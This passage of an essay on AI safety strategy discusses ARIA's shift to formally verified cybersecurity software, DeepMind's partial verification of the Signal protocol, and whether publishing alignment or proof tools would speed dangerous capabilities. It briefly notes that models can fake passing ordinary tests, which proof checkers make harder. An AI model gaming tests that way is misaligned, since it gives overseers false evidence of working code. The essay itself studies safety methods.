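ARIA has since cancelled or changed much of this plan. Shortly before applications closed, it stopped a competition that would have awarded £18 million to a specialised machine learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to expect ordinary AI models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no winner.

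ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme later moved its applications from physical systems such as power grids to cybersecurity. It had hoped to offer a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA considers that hypothesis falsified. The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write software and proofs that it is correct. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser.

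The new targets are narrower and easier to define. Dalrymple's leading example is a firewall that protects connections between parts of critical infrastructure. ARIA is inviting teams to build security software in eight-week cycles, with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each system and can look for places where the assumptions are false, which is a sensible response to the main objection.

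UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, describes a four-week project in which Google DeepMind applied an AI system called AlphaProof Code to the encryption behind the messaging app Signal. The system proved several of the protocol's main security properties and found no new flaws in those parts. When the researchers gave it older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that no proof was possible while they remained.

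Four weeks is quick for this kind of work, although earlier proofs by the Signal Foundation helped, people reviewed the important stages, and DeepMind did not disclose the cost. The project covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and a proof about encryption can't stop someone from reading a message over the user's shoulder. Cryptography is also an unusually favourable subject because experts had already given its goals exact mathematical definitions. Even "diamond" is harder to define in a way that would still hold after new discoveries in physics, and the goals that matter most in alignment are harder still to define.

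### Whether success would be dangerous

If researchers learned to build systems that people could read and direct, others could use the same knowledge to build more powerful AI. A developer who could retarget a system by pointing its planning at any concept might need less training to make it useful, but someone who stole the system could point it at a goal of their own. Attackers could also misuse proof tools. Failed proofs revealed Signal's old flaws, and in another program they could reveal a flaw that nobody had fixed.

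ARIA expects its tools to improve AI capabilities and welcomes this. It plans to publish them so that leading AI companies can train models on hard problems, such as verifying a firewall. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker gives better feedback than ordinary tests because a program has to be right in every case, which is harder for a model to fake. He thinks everyone gains, since models that are better at proofs would make the safety tools more valuable. This seems right for verified software, but the companies would also have models that reason better in general.

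MIRI took the more cautious view in 2018, and it kept its research private partly because it feared that theory might lead to unexpected advances. Soares acknowledged arguments on the other side. If gradient descent was already close to producing AGI, a new theory would arrive too late to affect capabilities much. The theory might also be as harmless as interval arithmetic. A long delay in publishing would leave other researchers less time to use the results, and somebody else might discover them independently. Soares thought AGI might come soon, but he did not want a policy that would be unsafe if it came later.

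The case for secrecy has weakened since then. AI has advanced very quickly through gradient descent, without help from MIRI's unpublished theory, and ARIA changed its plans because progress was faster than it expected. A readable but far less efficient method would add little to this progress.

A readable method as efficient as gradient descent would be more dangerous, because even companies that don't intend to read what they build would have good reason to adopt it.
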